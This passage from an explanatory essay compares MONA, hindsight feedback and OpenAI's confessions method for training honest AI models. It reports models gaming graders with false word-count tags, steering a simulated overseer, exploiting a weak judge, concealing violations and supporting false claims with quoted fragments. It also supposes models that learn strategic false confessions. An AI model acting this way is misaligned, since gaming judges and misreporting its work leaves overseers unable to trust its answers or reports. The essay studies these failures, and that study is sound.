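where γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the neglected part could be worth up to 3.1 points after 10 steps but less than 0.05 after 50. A long enough simulation therefore captures nearly everything that matters by this measure, provided that it is accurate for that long.

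Farquhar and colleagues also object to hindsight feedback because rewarding an agent for outcomes, even simulated ones, gives it a reason to steer whoever produces those outcomes. Their model did this when it passed hints about nationality to a frozen copy of itself. They rank ways of approving actions by safety, and put simulated outcomes below an overseer's own predictions. For future systems that plan better than people do, they prefer the overseer's predictions, along with other methods to protect the overseer.

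Whether to evaluate an agent before or after seeing the outcome seems to depend on whether it can more easily corrupt the judgement or the outcome. A chatbot can easily persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't give the television more pixels, so hindsight is better there. An agent that manages a company's accounts might be able to make the quarterly figures look good, so reading its plan carefully could be safer than waiting for the figures.

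### Rewarding an honest report separately

Both methods are meant to make the rating of an answer more accurate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves that rating alone and adds a separate report. After the model answers, a system message requests a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the answer's reward.

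In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure. It then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a grader who didn't count the words that the lengths were right. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

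OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. How reassuring that is depends on how often the model broke instructions. It concealed about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, but 22 per cent if it did so in a fifth.

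A more informative experiment used a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which the weak judge rated as more accurate and a stronger judge rated as less accurate. Its confessions became more honest over the same period, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of its violations.

OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past the judge. A hypothetical example shows how the same weak judge could encourage a model to deceive in its answer but be honest in its confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50 per cent of the time. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can always be honest, because it only has to report what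 it did. If a true admission earns 0.9 points, and a false denial earns 1 point when the judge believes it and nothing otherwise, the denial earns more on average only if the judge believes it more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Misleading the honesty judge

A confession also earns its reward by convincing a judge, so the comparison of 1 with 10 can arise again if some false confessions are convincing enough. Denials would be safest for the model where the judge can't check them. For example, a judge without the source passage can't tell whether a model invented a quotation, so claiming that the quotation is accurate may score as well as admitting that it isn't. A model might also learn to confess to small faults, such as an overlong sentence, because candour about these makes the rest of its report more believable.

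OpenAI didn't find this. It reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. But it calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little data and computation, and says a key assumption is that telling the truth is easy. More training would give a model more chances to find a denial that works.

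A model's own confusion seriously limits what its confession can reveal. If the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment didn't represent their faulty programs as wrong, they could confess honestly and still report that the programs work.

Confessions also leave the reward for a misleading answer in place. OpenAI writes that they "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", and training would continue to reinforce the false word counts in the letter. If a developer subtracted points from an answer whenever the confession admitted a fault, training would favour answers that lead to clean confessions. A model can get a clean confession by answering honestly or by making mistakes it doesn't notice. Rewarding unnoticed mistakes would make confessions less useful as a warning. OpenAI avoids this by rewarding the answer and the confession separately and using confessions mainly for monitoring.

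### Which misleading answers still pay

Each proposal deals with a different way of winning approval. A shopping chatbot might spend several conversations gaining a customer's trust so that she will believe a false claim later. Another might falsely tell her that a television has 8K resolution. A third might give her a persuasive but wrong interpretation of a novel, which she never has reason to check.

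| Method | Building trust for a later lie | A lie that the outcome exposes | An error that no outcome exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | Removes the credit for preparing the lie | Still rewards it if the overseer believes it | Still rewards it if the overseer believes it |
| Hindsight feedback | Removes the gain only if the simulation reaches the later harm | Removes the gain if the simulation is accurate and independent | Still rewards it |
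| Confessions | Can reveal the plan, but doesn't remove the reward | Can reveal the lie, but doesn't remove the reward | Can reveal the error only if the model knows of it |

The methods could partly fill one another's gaps. A developer could train a chatbot myopically on hindsight ratings of each reply, and use confessions to look for lies that the simulation missed. The chatbot would still have some reason to influence the simulated customer's choices, the danger that Farquhar and colleagues found in outcome-based approval. Nobody has published a test of the three together.

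The cases in the last column are the hardest to deal with, and they include some of the answers that misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Their model supported its claim that the Belphins were aliens by quoting real fragments of the story. It did this in a single reply, so there was no earlier step to remove credit from, and believing the reply would have no consequences that a simulator could show the reader. If the model also treated the claim as true, asking it to confess would not reveal the error. To penalise that answer, a training signal would have to come from someone who had read the story carefully or from an answer key, as in the control that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness.
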